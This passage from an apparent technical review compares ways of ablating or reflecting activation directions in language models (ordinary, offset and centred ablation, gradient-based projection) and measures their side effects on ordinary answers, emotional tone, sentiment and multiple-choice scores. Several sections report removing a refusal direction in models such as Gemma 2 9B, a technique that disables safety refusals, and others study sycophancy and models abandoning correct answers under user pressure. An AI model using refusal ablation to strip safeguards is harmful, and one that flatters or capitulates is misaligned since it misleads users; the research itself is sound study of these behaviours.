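The overlap sets a minimum for how strongly ablation affects ordinary text. Ignoring the sign, the average cosine between ordinary activations and r equals the overlap multiplied by the average cosine between those activations and their shared average. In Llama 3.2 3B, the overlap was 0.44 and the average cosine with r was −0.28, which suggests that ordinary activations have an average cosine of about 0.64 (0.28 / 0.44) with their shared average. The same calculation gives about 0.93 for Gemma 2 9B, so its activations cluster much more tightly.

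The edit's strength multiplies the bias on every text, so reducing it doesn't make the edit more selective. Halving the strength halves both the effect on cheerful text and the damage to ordinary text.

To measure the damage, Dang and Ngo generated answers to 100 everyday instructions with and without each edit. They counted an answer as rewritten if its text similarity to the unedited answer was below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared ordinary mean-difference ablation with a centred version that has no overlap. Centring almost always kept more answers from being rewritten in models with more overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across the eight models.

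Part of that correlation is built in, because centring changes nothing when the overlap is zero. The size of the benefit is more informative. Centring preserved 12 to 40 percentage points more ordinary answers in the four models with an overlap above 0.3, while the difference was at most 5 points in the four with an overlap below 0.13.

Overlap doesn't predict how many answers an ablation will change in total. Ordinary ablation changed 59% of answers in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, where the overlap was 0.02, but 44% in Llama 3.2 3B, where it was 0.44. Answers change more easily in some models than in others, since one different token early on can lead to a different answer.

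A rewritten answer isn't necessarily worse. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, even ablating a random direction changed the wording of most completions. When Dang and Ngo had another model compare edited and unedited answers, the shares of wins and losses were within 10 points of each other in 23 of 24 combinations of model and method. The amount of rewriting therefore measures how much an edit interferes, but is only a weak measure of lost quality.

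### The collapse index

The table of four tokens showed how a large bias can make the same token win repeatedly. The collapse index compares the size of the bias with the differences between the model's own scores:

index = s · √d · |cos(h, r)| · (standard deviation of the footprint / standard deviation of the scores)

Here s is the strength of the edit, which is 1 for ordinary ablation. The standard deviations are taken across the vocabulary. In the four-token example, the index is about 0.6 with g = 1 and about 3.5 with g = 6. When the index is well below 1, the bias only reorders tokens that already had similar scores. When it is around 1 or above, the bias can outweigh the differences between the model's original scores.

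Dang and Ngo calculated the average index for 144 combinations of model, direction and calibration sample. They counted a reply as collapsed if it was at least 200 bytes long and a compression program could shrink it to less than 20% of its original size. Ordinary prose of that length shrinks to 40–60%.

On prompts that call for the targeted behaviour, only six of the 144 combinations had an average index above 1. All six used ordinary mean-difference ablation on Gemma 2 9B. Their index was 1.03, and half of their replies collapsed. In the other 138, the index was at most 0.90 and an average of 0.6% of replies collapsed. The footprint in Gemma 2 9B raised the scores of tokens such as "AnchorStyles" and "EconPapers", which don't belong in a normal answer.

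The evidence for a threshold at exactly 1 is weak, because only one model crossed it. Dang and Ngo also varied the strength of the edit on Gemma 2 9B. The index is proportional to strength, so the approximate values are easy to work out:

| Strength | Approximate index | Collapsed replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1% |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.03 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 1.29 | 83% |

Collapse had already begun at an index of 0.77 in this model, while only 1% of Gemma 2 2B's replies collapsed at 0.90. The index is a useful warning, but collapse can begin below 1, and the threshold varies between models.

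On ordinary prompts, the fall in the index after centring predicted how many answers centring would save from being rewritten (correlation 0.98). The index itself, like overlap, was a poor predictor of the total number of rewritten answers (correlation 0.39).

### Resetting the component to its ordinary average

If zero isn't a normal value, an obvious remedy is to use a value that is. The affine offset in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* keeps the direction r but resets the component to c, its average in ordinary text:

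h' = h − (h·r − c)r

For the earlier activation (5, 0, 2), with r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and c = −0.2, the component is 3. The edit subtracts 3.2r = (1.92, 2.56, 0), which leaves (3.08, −2.56, 2). Zeroing the component gave (3.2, −2.4, 2). The results are close because the ordinary component was near zero. In the two-number example, where c = 8, the offset leaves the ordinary average at (0, 10) and moves the cheerful average to the same point.

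The edit can make plain text more cheerful if the reference average includes cheerful text. The one-direction LEACE formula uses the average over cheerful and plain text together, which is 2.3 in the earlier example. Plain text with a component of −0.2 would therefore be moved to 2.3. Marshall and colleagues avoid this by averaging only over text without the trait. Their full method can also add back a chosen fraction of the difference between the averages for text with and without the trait, which lets the user set a level of the trait instead of removing it.

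In a test on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model rather than a transformer, ordinary ablation produced strings of numbers and word fragments, while the offset produced coherent text. The difference is striking, but it comes from a single model. A better reference value also doesn't remove the need to choose the layer carefully. A suitable layer near the middle of each model had to be found by inspecting the results, because a poor choice either had no effect or caused nonsense.

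An edit can damage ordinary text even if its formula includes a constant. *Representation Surgery* (2024) uses an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) to give toxic activations the same average and pattern of variation as non-toxic ones. Applying the map to all activations raised GPT-2-style perplexity on Wikipedia text from 22.6 to 54.0.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, and a perplexity of 54 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 54 equally likely tokens. The map also alters harmless activations, which don't need correcting. The paper's main experiments applied the map only to toxic activations.

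### Projecting the shared average out of the direction

Dang and Ngo keep zero as the target and change the direction instead. If m is the average direction of ordinary activations, scaled to length one, the centred direction is

r_c = r − (r·m)m, rescaled to length one

This direction is perpendicular to m, so it has no overlap. The ordinary average has no component along it, and ablation leaves that average where it is. In the two-number example, m = (0, 1), so centring turns r = (0.6, 0.8) into (1, 0). The table compares the three edits, and includes an ordinary activation that is a little longer than average:

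| Activation | Zeroing along r | Offset along r | Zeroing along r_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (0, 10) | (−4.8, 3.6) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| Longer ordinary activation (0, 12) | (−5.76, 4.32) | (−0.96, 10.72) | (0, 12) |
| Cheerful average (3, 14) | (−4.8, 3.6) | (0, 10) | (0, 14) |

The offset keeps the ordinary average fixed but still changes (0, 12), because extra length along m is measured as extra cheerfulness when r overlaps m. Centring leaves (0, 12) unchanged but doesn't make the two averages identical, so it doesn't guarantee linear guardedness. A classifier could still tell (0, 14) from (0, 10). This difference is harmless after the last layer, because the rescaling step gives both activations the same scores, but it might matter at an earlier layer.

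Centring also loses some of the distance between the two groups' averages. With an overlap of ω, it keeps √(1 − ω²) of that distance, or 88% at the highest overlap among the eight models (0.47). The offset keeps the full distance, so it has a somewhat stronger effect on the trait.

These are the percentages of ordinary answers that each edit rewrote:

| Model | Overlap | Zeroing along r | Offset along r | Zeroing along r_c |
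|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.02 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.03 | 30.2 | 29.5 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.04 | 35.2 | 41.0 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.13 | 67.5 | 55.0 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.32 | 87.5 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 45.8 | 72.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.44 | 44.2 | 71.7 | 25.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 73.2 | 72.2 | 32.8 |

Centring did better than the offset by 39 to 46 points in the last three models. Both remedies cut the collapse rate in Gemma 2 9B from 50% to 1%, so the offset restored fluency there, but it did not keep the answers close to the originals. The offset was also the only edit that clearly lowered their quality. The judge preferred the unedited answer in 28% of comparisons and the edited one in 4.5%.

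In both Llama models, the offset rewrote far more answers than plain zeroing did, which is surprising for a remedy. One likely reason is that Dang and Ngo measured c at the last token of the prompt but applied it throughout the reply, where the ordinary component is different. When they measured c on generated tokens instead, the offset became over four times as selective in Llama 3.1 8B and about twice as selective in Gemma 2 9B. Centring was still about twice as selective as the improved offset in both models. Dang and Ngo didn't repeat the test of rewritten answers with the improved offset, so the table probably understates how well offsets can work.

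Even the centred edit changed between a quarter and three quarters of ordinary answers. This edit removes the average effect on ordinary text, but individual activations still have small components along r_c, and the factor √d magnifies them. Standard exam scores hardly changed under any of the three edits, so they wouldn't have revealed the effect on ordinary answers.

### Cleaning the direction of other abilities

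Removing a direction can damage specific abilities even if the direction has no overlap with the shared average. If the cheerful examples contain less mathematics than the plain ones, the mean difference will partly be a direction for mathematics. The remedy is to estimate directions for the abilities worth protecting and subtract them from r.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, did this while studying how models handle politically sensitive topics. For each of five areas, including mathematics, coding, reasoning and writing, he ran eight prompts and recorded the average activation and the main direction in which the activations varied, which gave ten vectors. He then used regression to find the part of r that could be written as a combination of these vectors, and subtracted it from r.

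Cleaning reduced the overlap with these vectors from about 7% to about 0%. In the one model where Frank logged results for both directions, the cleaned and uncleaned versions changed its behaviour equally at every layer. This suggests that cleaning didn't weaken the intended effect, but the initial overlap was too small to show how much cleaning can help. Cristofano (2026) reports a larger benefit in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*. In four of five models, the cleaned direction disturbed predictions on Wikipedia text far less than the raw one.

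Frank's procedure may also do some centring by accident. If all activations share a large average, the average activation for eight mathematics prompts will mostly point in the same direction, so subtracting this mathematics average from r removes much of r's overlap with the shared average. This is an inference from the geometry that Frank didn't test.

Cleaning has two drawbacks when the target is tone. Eight prompts give only a rough estimate of a direction, and Frank found that comparisons between directions based on eight pairs of prompts could be badly misleading. Tone is also part of writing, so protecting a general "writing" direction could protect the trait the edit is meant to remove.

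When Frank ablated the direction for sensitive political topics in Qwen 3 8B, one of the models he tested, 39% of its answers described the wrong historical event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen Square. Cleaning is meant to prevent this kind of damage. Frank concludes that the direction also carried factual knowledge about the topic. But his edits were very strong, subtracting between 2 and 20 times the component. Strength alone probably doesn't explain the errors, because a different direction produced no wrong events in the same series of tests. Still, subtracting the component only once might have caused fewer errors.

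### Learning the replacement value

The ordinary average is a sensible replacement value, but it may not be the least harmful one. If a component is −5 in questions and 5 in statements, its average is 0, a value it never has in either.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) use gradient descent to find the constant replacement value that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones. They explain that a replacement value can do harm through deletion, which removes information the model needed, or through spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing can make the input resemble a different one or create a combination of values that never occurred in training. Every constant deletes the same information, so any difference in harm between constants must come from spoofing.

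They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with zero, its average, or a learned constant. For the median component, the learned constant did 11.1% as much harm as zero and 33.0% as much as the average. Most of the apparent damage from zeroing therefore came from the value zero itself, and using the average instead removed only part of that damage.

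For a single direction, the same idea gives

h' = h − (h·r)r + a·r

where a is a number learned from ordinary text. Zeroing is the case a = 0, and the affine offset is the case a = c. But Li and Janson replaced whole components on a narrow task, so their percentages may not carry over to directions or to tone. A learned value also has to come with a check on the trait, because the constant that best preserves the model's predictions could preserve some of its cheerfulness as well.

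### What this implies for reflection

The gradient-based projection that Oozeer and colleagues tested reflects the component instead of zeroing it. None of these studies measured how reflection affects ordinary text when the direction overlaps the shared average, so most of what follows is inference.

Reflection is the same edit with a strength of 2. After the last layer, it doubles the bias on the vocabulary scores and therefore the collapse index. Preserving the activation's length doesn't prevent this, because the rescaling step discards the length. Preserving the length does keep τ at 1, so reflection wouldn't sharpen the probabilities as zeroing does when the software samples tokens.

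In the two-number example, reflection moves the ordinary average from (0, 10) to (−9.6, −2.8). Its component along the direction changes from 8 to −8, which is even further from normal than the 0 that ablation produces.

Doubling the indices measured for ordinary mean-difference ablation gives a rough forecast of how reflection (ablation at a strength of 2) would affect the eight models. On prompts that call for the targeted behaviour, the index would exceed 1 in three models, up from one model. On ordinary prompts, the index for Gemma 2 9B would reach about 1.1. Reflection may be safe for directions with a small index. The emotion directions tested in *Centered Ablation* had low indices, and a strength of 2 caused no collapse, as those indices would suggest.

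The implications for K-Steering are less clear, since Oozeer and colleagues tested it at layer 14 rather than after the last layer. The shared average is the same for every tone, so it doesn't help a classifier distinguish tones, and the classifier's gradient may overlap little with it. But training doesn't force the overlap to be small, and Oozeer and colleagues didn't report it. Measuring it would only require comparing the gradients with the average activation on ordinary prompts.

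If the overlap turned out to be large, there are two natural repairs. One is to reflect around the ordinary component instead of zero:

h' = h − 2(h·r − c)r

This leaves the ordinary average unchanged but no longer preserves every activation's length. The other option is to project the shared average out of each gradient before reflecting. That also leaves the ordinary average unchanged and preserves every activation's length, so it seems the better match for a method based on reflection.

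## Is a tone carried by a single direction?

Centring protects ordinary text, but it can't make a tone depend on one direction. If a model can write sadly without the direction researchers removed, its writing will still be sad. This seems to be a bigger problem for a tone that runs through a whole answer than for a choice the model makes in its first few words.

### One choice or many small ones

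A reply that begins "Could you tell me more about" will almost certainly go on to ask a question, so an edit that changes those opening words changes the whole reply. Refusal is also mostly determined by the opening words. *Centered Ablation* reports that in Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between the activation and the centred refusal direction is 0.27 at the first token of the reply, but only 0.09 to 0.13 at later tokens. Ablation therefore has the most effect at the start of the reply.

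A story can convey sadness through many separate cues, such as an empty chair or an unopened letter, rather than at a single moment. Suppose a story has ten cues, an edit removes each one independently with a probability of 60%, and a reader needs at least three to find the story sad. On average four cues would remain, and 83% of the stories would still seem sad. A behaviour that depended on a single cue would survive in only 40% of replies.

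The model can also recover the tone as it writes, because the user's request for a sad story and the text written so far both remain in its context. Even if the edit prevents the word "lonely", the next sentence can still be sad, following from the funeral in the opening paragraph.

A stronger edit doesn't solve this, because strengthening an edit made after the last layer multiplies its effect on all text by the same factor. If sad text has only a small cosine with every direction whose removal barely affects ordinary text, no single direction can remove the sadness selectively.

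### Removing emotions from stories

Dang and Ngo tested whether a single direction carries a tone, using happiness, sadness, anger and fear. They computed mean-difference directions for all four emotions in eight models, but generated stories with only three: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each prompt specified one of 40 new topics and an emotion for the main character to feel. They removed that emotion's direction after the last layer as the model wrote, then used Qwen3 8B to judge whether the emotion was present in the story.

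Ablation at the usual strength had almost no effect. Averaged across the three models, the four emotions and three versions of the edit (ordinary, offset and centred), the share of stories with the intended emotion fell by 2.9 percentage points. Emotion words became 17% less frequent.

Dang and Ngo then increased the strength. These averages cover happiness, sadness and fear, with 360 stories behind each figure:

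| Strength | Emotion words, ordinary ablation | Judged emotion, ordinary ablation | Emotion words, centred ablation | Judged emotion, centred ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14% | −1.1 points | −24% | −3.6 points |
| 2 | −26% | −10.6 points | −43% | −10.8 points |
| 3 | +470% | −21.4 points | −60% | −19.2 points |

At triple strength, the centred edit removed 60% of the emotion words but lowered the judged emotion by only 19 points. It also rewrote 53% to 62% of the answers to unrelated everyday prompts. The ordinary edit lowered the judged emotion slightly more, but it made 55% of the stories collapse in the worst combination of model and emotion, compared with 5% for the centred edit. The 470% rise in emotion words came from Gemma 2 9B, which repeated them in loops.

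The words probably fell faster than the emotion because the edit always affects the same part of the vocabulary. For sadness, it suppresses tokens such as "melancholy" and "loneliness", but a model can tell a sad story without either word.

The middle row uses a strength of 2, which is reflection, so it is also a small test of reflecting along a fixed direction, which Oozeer and colleagues' comparison did not include. With the ordinary direction, reflection lowered the judged emotion by 10.6 points, compared with 1.1 for zeroing. This makes it more plausible that some of the success of gradient-based projection came from reflection, although the two experiments edited different layers.

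Anger hardly changed at any strength. In almost all eight models, the tokens that the anger direction suppressed most were closing quotation marks, often after an exclamation mark or question mark, because the angry characters in the calibration stories shout. The direction had captured only this one way of writing angrily, and when the edit suppressed the dialogue, the models put the anger into the narration instead. At triple strength, the share of stories judged angry went from 90% to 88% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 90% to 85% in Gemma 2 9B, and stayed at 75% in Llama 3.1 8B. In the Qwen model, the frequency of anger words rose from 1.56 to 2.51 per 100 words.

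These weak effects were predictable from a measurement that requires no text generation. For all 32 combinations of model and emotion, Dang and Ngo checked how often centred ablation changed the model's top choice for the next token in stories with that emotion. The top choice changed at only 5% to 15% of tokens. In a 200-token passage, that would be 10 to 30 tokens, which is enough to alter the wording but often not the mood. For refusal, the edit changed the first token of most replies. This comparison somewhat understates the effect on emotion, because many words in a sad story, such as "the", have nothing to do with sadness.

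### What an edit after the last layer can't reach

These results are weak evidence about ablation at every layer, and Dang and Ngo make no claim about earlier layers. No attention step reads an edit made after the last layer, so the layers still compute each new token from unedited activations, and earlier edits affect that computation only through the text already generated. If the middle layers contain a plan for a sad ending, the edit leaves it unchanged.

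Removing a direction at every layer and token also changes the information available to later tokens, so it could remove much more of a tone. The ToneBank scores for mean-difference ablation are consistent with this, but that experiment had no random control.

The story test may also have been unusually hard. Asking for a character who feels sad partly determines the plot, so a flat account of a funeral might still count as sad. The judge also recognised the intended emotion in only 57% to 93% of the unedited stories, depending on the emotion and model, and tended to confuse happiness with pride and fear with nervousness. Practical questions such as how to boil an egg would make a better test, because a model can give the same answer cheerfully or plainly.

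### Sentiment in film reviews

The evidence for a single direction is much stronger in the 2023 sentiment experiment by Tigges and colleagues. They gave Pythia-2.8B one-sentence film reviews followed by "Review Sentiment:" and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the more likely next word. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the sentiment direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model lost 38 of its roughly 50 points of above-chance accuracy, which is the 76% loss mentioned earlier. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

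The direction was learned. In the earlier swapping test, the mean difference flipped far fewer predictions than a learned direction did, so ablating the mean difference might also have removed less.

Ablating the direction only at commas lowered performance by 18 points, nearly half of the total loss. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered it by 19 points. So almost all the information at the commas that helped the model classify the review seems to lie along one direction.

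Tigges and colleagues tested how much the model relies on the sentiment it collects at commas. They gave it short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and it had to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. They then swapped in activations from a story with the opposite preferences while keeping the attention patterns fixed. Swapping activations only at the words before the commas weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, compared with 37% for only the commas and 75% for both.

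Punctuation mattered more as more irrelevant text followed each phrase. In a version that used full stops, swapping the full stops had 29% as much effect as swapping the phrases before them. Adding 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase raised this to 115%.

Classification depends heavily on such collection points because the model has to compress a whole review into a one-word answer. If an edit removes the summary, the answer is close to a guess. When a model writes a cheerful reply, it makes hundreds of choices and can use the instruction to be cheerful for each one. It may also represent that instruction differently from the sentiment of words it reads. Stored sentiment could still matter in writing, since a comma at the end of one cheerful clause might help set the tone of the next. Tigges and colleagues tested the direction's effect on writing only by adding it, so they don't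 show whether ablating it would make the model's writing neutral.

Even on simple reading tasks, one direction didn't carry all the sentiment information. With the artificial reviews, Tigges and colleagues swapped GPT-2 small's activations at each review's adjective and verb. Swapping the full activations flipped 97% of the model's predictions, while swapping only the component along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3%. They also suspect that their direction might split into more specific ones, or might just be the main direction shared by several sentiment tasks.

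### Comparing removals of the same size

Ablating a meaningful direction usually changes activations much more than ablating a random one, and the random control in that experiment wasn't matched for the size of this change. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* measures how much this mismatch matters.

The study computed directions for eight emotions in two Qwen 2.5 models. Each was the average activation for one emotion minus the average for the other seven. These eight differences add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. The researchers removed all seven at one middle layer while the model classified 600 tweets as positive or negative, and compared this with removing seven random dimensions:

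| | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost, emotion dimensions | 9.33 points | 9.67 points |
| Accuracy lost, random dimensions | 0.78 points | 0.46 points |
| Share of squared length removed, emotion dimensions | 4.66% | 8.10% |
| Share of squared length removed, random dimensions | 0.77% | 0.35% |
| Extra accuracy lost when the edits have the same size | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |

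When the researchers weakened the emotion edit to match the size of a random one, it did more harm than the random edit by 2.39 points (about 14 tweets) in the smaller model and 1.10 points (about 7 tweets) in the larger one. Without matching, removing emotion seems to do 12 times as much harm as a random removal in the smaller model and 21 times as much in the larger one, but the emotion edit was also 6 and 23 times as large.

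These figures probably understate the effect of full removal. The size of the edit grows with the square of the fraction removed, so the matched edit removed only about 41% of the emotion component in the smaller model (√(0.77/4.66) ≈ 0.41) and 21% in the larger one. A useful second control would instead enlarge the random edit to match full emotion removal. Removing k random dimensions out of d removes about k/d of an activation's squared length, so this would take about 42 random dimensions in the smaller model and about 166 in the larger one.

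Both extra losses on tweets were statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons. But the larger model's confidence interval included zero when adjusted for all eight, and the researchers had already examined these tweets in earlier work. On film reviews, the extra losses were only 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction. The emotion directions clearly affect the smaller model's judgement of tweets, but the evidence for a broader effect is weak.

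Completely removing the seven emotion dimensions eliminated only about a quarter of each model's above-chance accuracy on tweets, whereas Tigges and colleagues eliminated three quarters with one direction. One likely reason is that they edited every layer and had trained their direction on the model's answers. The emotion dimensions also missed much of the sentiment. They contained only 57% to 59% of the squared length of a mean-difference sentiment direction for tweets, and 41% to 50% for film reviews. The number of directions removed is therefore a poor guide to how much of a trait is gone.

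### Choices at the start of a reply

The derailment experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* concerns a behaviour that is determined early. Llama 3.3 70B received 100 requests with a slightly uncomfortable premise, such as an unkind message. A reply counted as "derailed" if it asked a clarifying question instead of carrying out the request.

From the activation just before the first word, a linear classifier could predict derailment with 87% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A small model that hadn't written any of the replies allowed 72% accuracy, so part of the signal was simply that some requests were ambiguous. The experiment computed the mean difference on half of the requests, ablated it on the other half, and then exchanged the halves:

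| | No edit | Mean difference ablated | Random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 21 of 50 derailed | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second half | 23 of 50 derailed | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Across both halves, ablation stopped 32 derailments and caused 2. The two mean-difference directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so each half of the data gave nearly the same direction. The random control was probably a much smaller edit, for the reason given in the emotion study, but it still changed the wording of most replies. Whether the model asks a question therefore seems fairly robust to small disturbances.

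Additive steering reduced derailments more than ablation did. Subtracting a vector about as long as a typical activation cut them from 20 of 50 to none, and the text stayed fluent. Ablation left some derailments, so they can still occur when the component is zero. Those cases may depend on other directions, whose effect a large subtraction can outweigh.

An early choice doesn't guarantee that ablation will work, though. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied whether models abandon correct answers under pressure. A model answered a trivia question, and the user then objected with a remark such as "Are you certain about that?" For each model, the researchers computed the average difference between cases where it switched to a wrong answer and cases where it kept the right one. They compared cases only within the same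 question, so that the direction wouldn't simply separate hard questions from easy ones. They then ablated it at every layer on new questions:

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Correct answers reversed before ablation | Change after ablation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
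| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Ablation had a detectable effect only in Qwen 2.5 7B, which still made about three quarters of its reversals. The direction in the smallest model separated the two outcomes better than chance, but ablating it made no clear difference. This is another sign that a model can contain information about a behaviour without relying on it.

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that ablation works when a direction separates the outcomes well enough, but three models are too few to establish that. A random direction in Qwen 2.5 7B would also have been a more convincing negative control than the one they used, which was the weak direction in the smaller Qwen model. In a separate check, lowering the numerical precision of the calculations changed the verdict on about one reply in ten, so even slight disturbances can alter many outcomes.

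Models may also give in to pressure in more than one way. In Qwen 2.5 7B, plain doubt alone reversed the answers to 49 questions, and an emotional appeal alone reversed 15. In Llama 3.1 8B, plain doubt alone reversed 19 and an emotional appeal alone reversed 45. A direction averaged over all kinds of pressure might fit none of them well.

### One label, several directions

People often call both flattery and excessive agreement "sycophancy". Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated the two using simple arithmetic and factual claims. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, a reply can agree or disagree, and either reply can also praise the user. They computed one mean-difference direction for praise, one for agreement with false claims and one for agreement with true claims.

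In Qwen3 30B, the praise direction was close to perpendicular to the directions for true and false agreement at every layer, with cosine similarities below 0.2. The two agreement directions were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a similarity of about 0.99, but their similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. Ablating an early agreement direction would therefore affect both kinds of agreement, while ablating a later one could be more selective.

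Adding each direction strongly changed the behaviour it corresponded to and had very little effect on the other two. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller models. They didn't test ablation. The unedited model almost never agreed with false claims on this task, so ablation would have had little to remove.

The geometry does suggest what ablation would do. If r₁ is the praise direction and r₂ is an agreement direction, removing r₁ changes the component along r₂ to

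h·r₂ − (h·r₁)(r₁·r₂)

If an activation has a praise component of 5 and an agreement component of 4, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, removing the praise component reduces the agreement component to 4 − 5 × 0.2 = 3, which leaves most of the agreement in place.

Computing a single "sycophancy" direction from examples that contain both praise and agreement creates a different problem. Suppose the first number in an activation represents praise, the second represents agreement, and the mean difference has equal parts of each. Ablation turns (4, 4) into (0, 0), as intended. But it turns a reply with praise and no special tendency to agree, (4, 0), into (2, −2). Half the praise remains, and the model may now disagree with users who are right. Labels such as "warm" or "friendly" could cause the same problem if they combine praise, agreement and informal wording. Computing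 a direction for each part, checking the cosines between them, and removing only the unwanted ones would be safer.

Even several directions may not be enough to carry a tone. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used system prompts to make a Gemma 2 model agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. An AI judge that saw only the text identified the type of reply only 57.8% of the time, but a linear classifier separated the types perfectly using the model's activations. Adding eight directions for each type to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift toward approval-seeking, 86% toward warmth and 40% toward conflict avoidance. Removing the same directions had less than 7% of the effect of deleting the whole activation, after subtracting the effect of random directions.

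Jain and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that the model also stores the same information elsewhere. However, they removed the directions only at the last token and at one layer at a time, so later layers could still draw on the unchanged earlier tokens. They also measured the next-token prediction rather than the finished reply. A stronger test would remove the directions at every token and layer, then ask readers whether the reply still sounds warm.

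## When does each method preserve capability?

Most evidence on whether removing a tone preserves capability concerns fixed directions. For gradient-based projection, the closest exam results come from Oozeer and colleagues, who tested K-Steering on MMLU questions. But they used the general version of K-Steering, which takes a gradient step of adjustable strength, and compared it only with adding mean differences. They didn't test projection removal, and both methods steered the model toward tones instead of removing them.

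### K-Steering's exam test

The test used the first three questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. That makes 171 questions, so each one is worth about 0.6 percentage points. The scores are averages over all combinations of one, two or three ToneBank tones:

| Model | Tones combined | Unedited | Gradient steps | Adding mean differences | Questions lost by adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | 1 | 0.579 | 0.579 | 0.579 | 0 |
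| Olmo 2 7B | 2 | 0.579 | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.7 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 3 | 0.579 | 0.579 | 0.561 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.540 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.528 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.555 | 3.1 |

Adding mean differences reduced the number of correct answers by at most about eight out of 171. The drop could be due to chance, depending on how many answers changed in each direction, which can't be determined from the averages. If eight answers became wrong and none became right, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.008 in a sign test). If 14 became wrong and 6 became right, the net loss would be the same, but p would be 0.12.

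Gradient steps had almost no effect on the scores. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six tones, so the last row summarises 3,420 answers from Llama 3.2 3B. The score rounds to 0.573, which means a net loss of at most two correct answers across all 3,420.

That result doesn't apply to projection removal, because reflection has no adjustable strength and can move an activation much further than a small gradient step does.

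The removal experiment provides some indirect evidence, because incoherent replies earned no credit. If a fraction c of the replies was coherent, the success rate was at most c and the mean strength was at most 5c, so the score was at most c². This means c was at least the square root of the score. Across the six tones, this lower bound ranges from 83% to 89% after mean-difference ablation and from 65% (for the expert tone) to 89% after gradient-based projection. The true figures could be much higher, since coherent replies that keep the tone also lower the score. However, these figures don't measure accuracy, and a coherent reply can still be wrong.

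### Why multiple-choice scores hide damage

*Centered Ablation* reports a larger exam test, using 1,000 MMLU questions and eight chat models. Dang and Ngo removed a refusal direction after the last layer, using ordinary, offset and centred ablation. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.7 points. On Gemma 2 2B, the MMLU score rose from 56.4% to 57.1% under ordinary ablation, but 88% of the model's answers to 100 everyday instructions changed.

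The exam missed the rewriting because of how it works. The model doesn't write an answer. The software looks at the scores of four tokens, A, B, C and D, and takes the highest. As explained earlier, ablation after the last layer subtracts a multiple of a fixed footprint from the vocabulary scores. Suppose the multiple is 5:

| Token | Score before | Footprint | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.2 | 5 |
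| B | 9 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| C | 5 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| D | 4 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Here | 4 | −1.2 | 10 |

The multiple-choice exam still records B because it scores only the four answer letters, even though the model would now begin with "Here" if it were writing freely. A direction for tone is unlikely to favour one letter over another, so the model's choice of letter can stay the same after an edit that changes most of its prose.

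To answer an exam question, the model chooses one token, while an everyday answer takes hundreds of choices. If an edit changed each choice independently with a probability of 1%, it would alter about 1% of exam answers, but a 256-token reply would have a 92% chance of containing at least one change.

Accuracy on the exam can stay the same even when the model's answers change. For example, 50 right answers might become wrong while 50 wrong ones become right. Reporting both counts would reveal these changes.

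Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found a similar gap with additive steering. They steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward and away from six personas, including a humorous one and a passionate one, and had GPT-4.1 mini rate the coherence of the replies. For all but one persona, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the replies were already incoherent. Scores on an instruction-following test fell modestly, but only after coherence had started to decline.

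Izawa and colleagues used the unedited model to compute the perplexity of the edited model's text. Perplexity showed no clear relationship with coherence, so it was also an unreliable warning. One possible reason is that repeated sentences are easy to predict, which can give repetitive text low perplexity.

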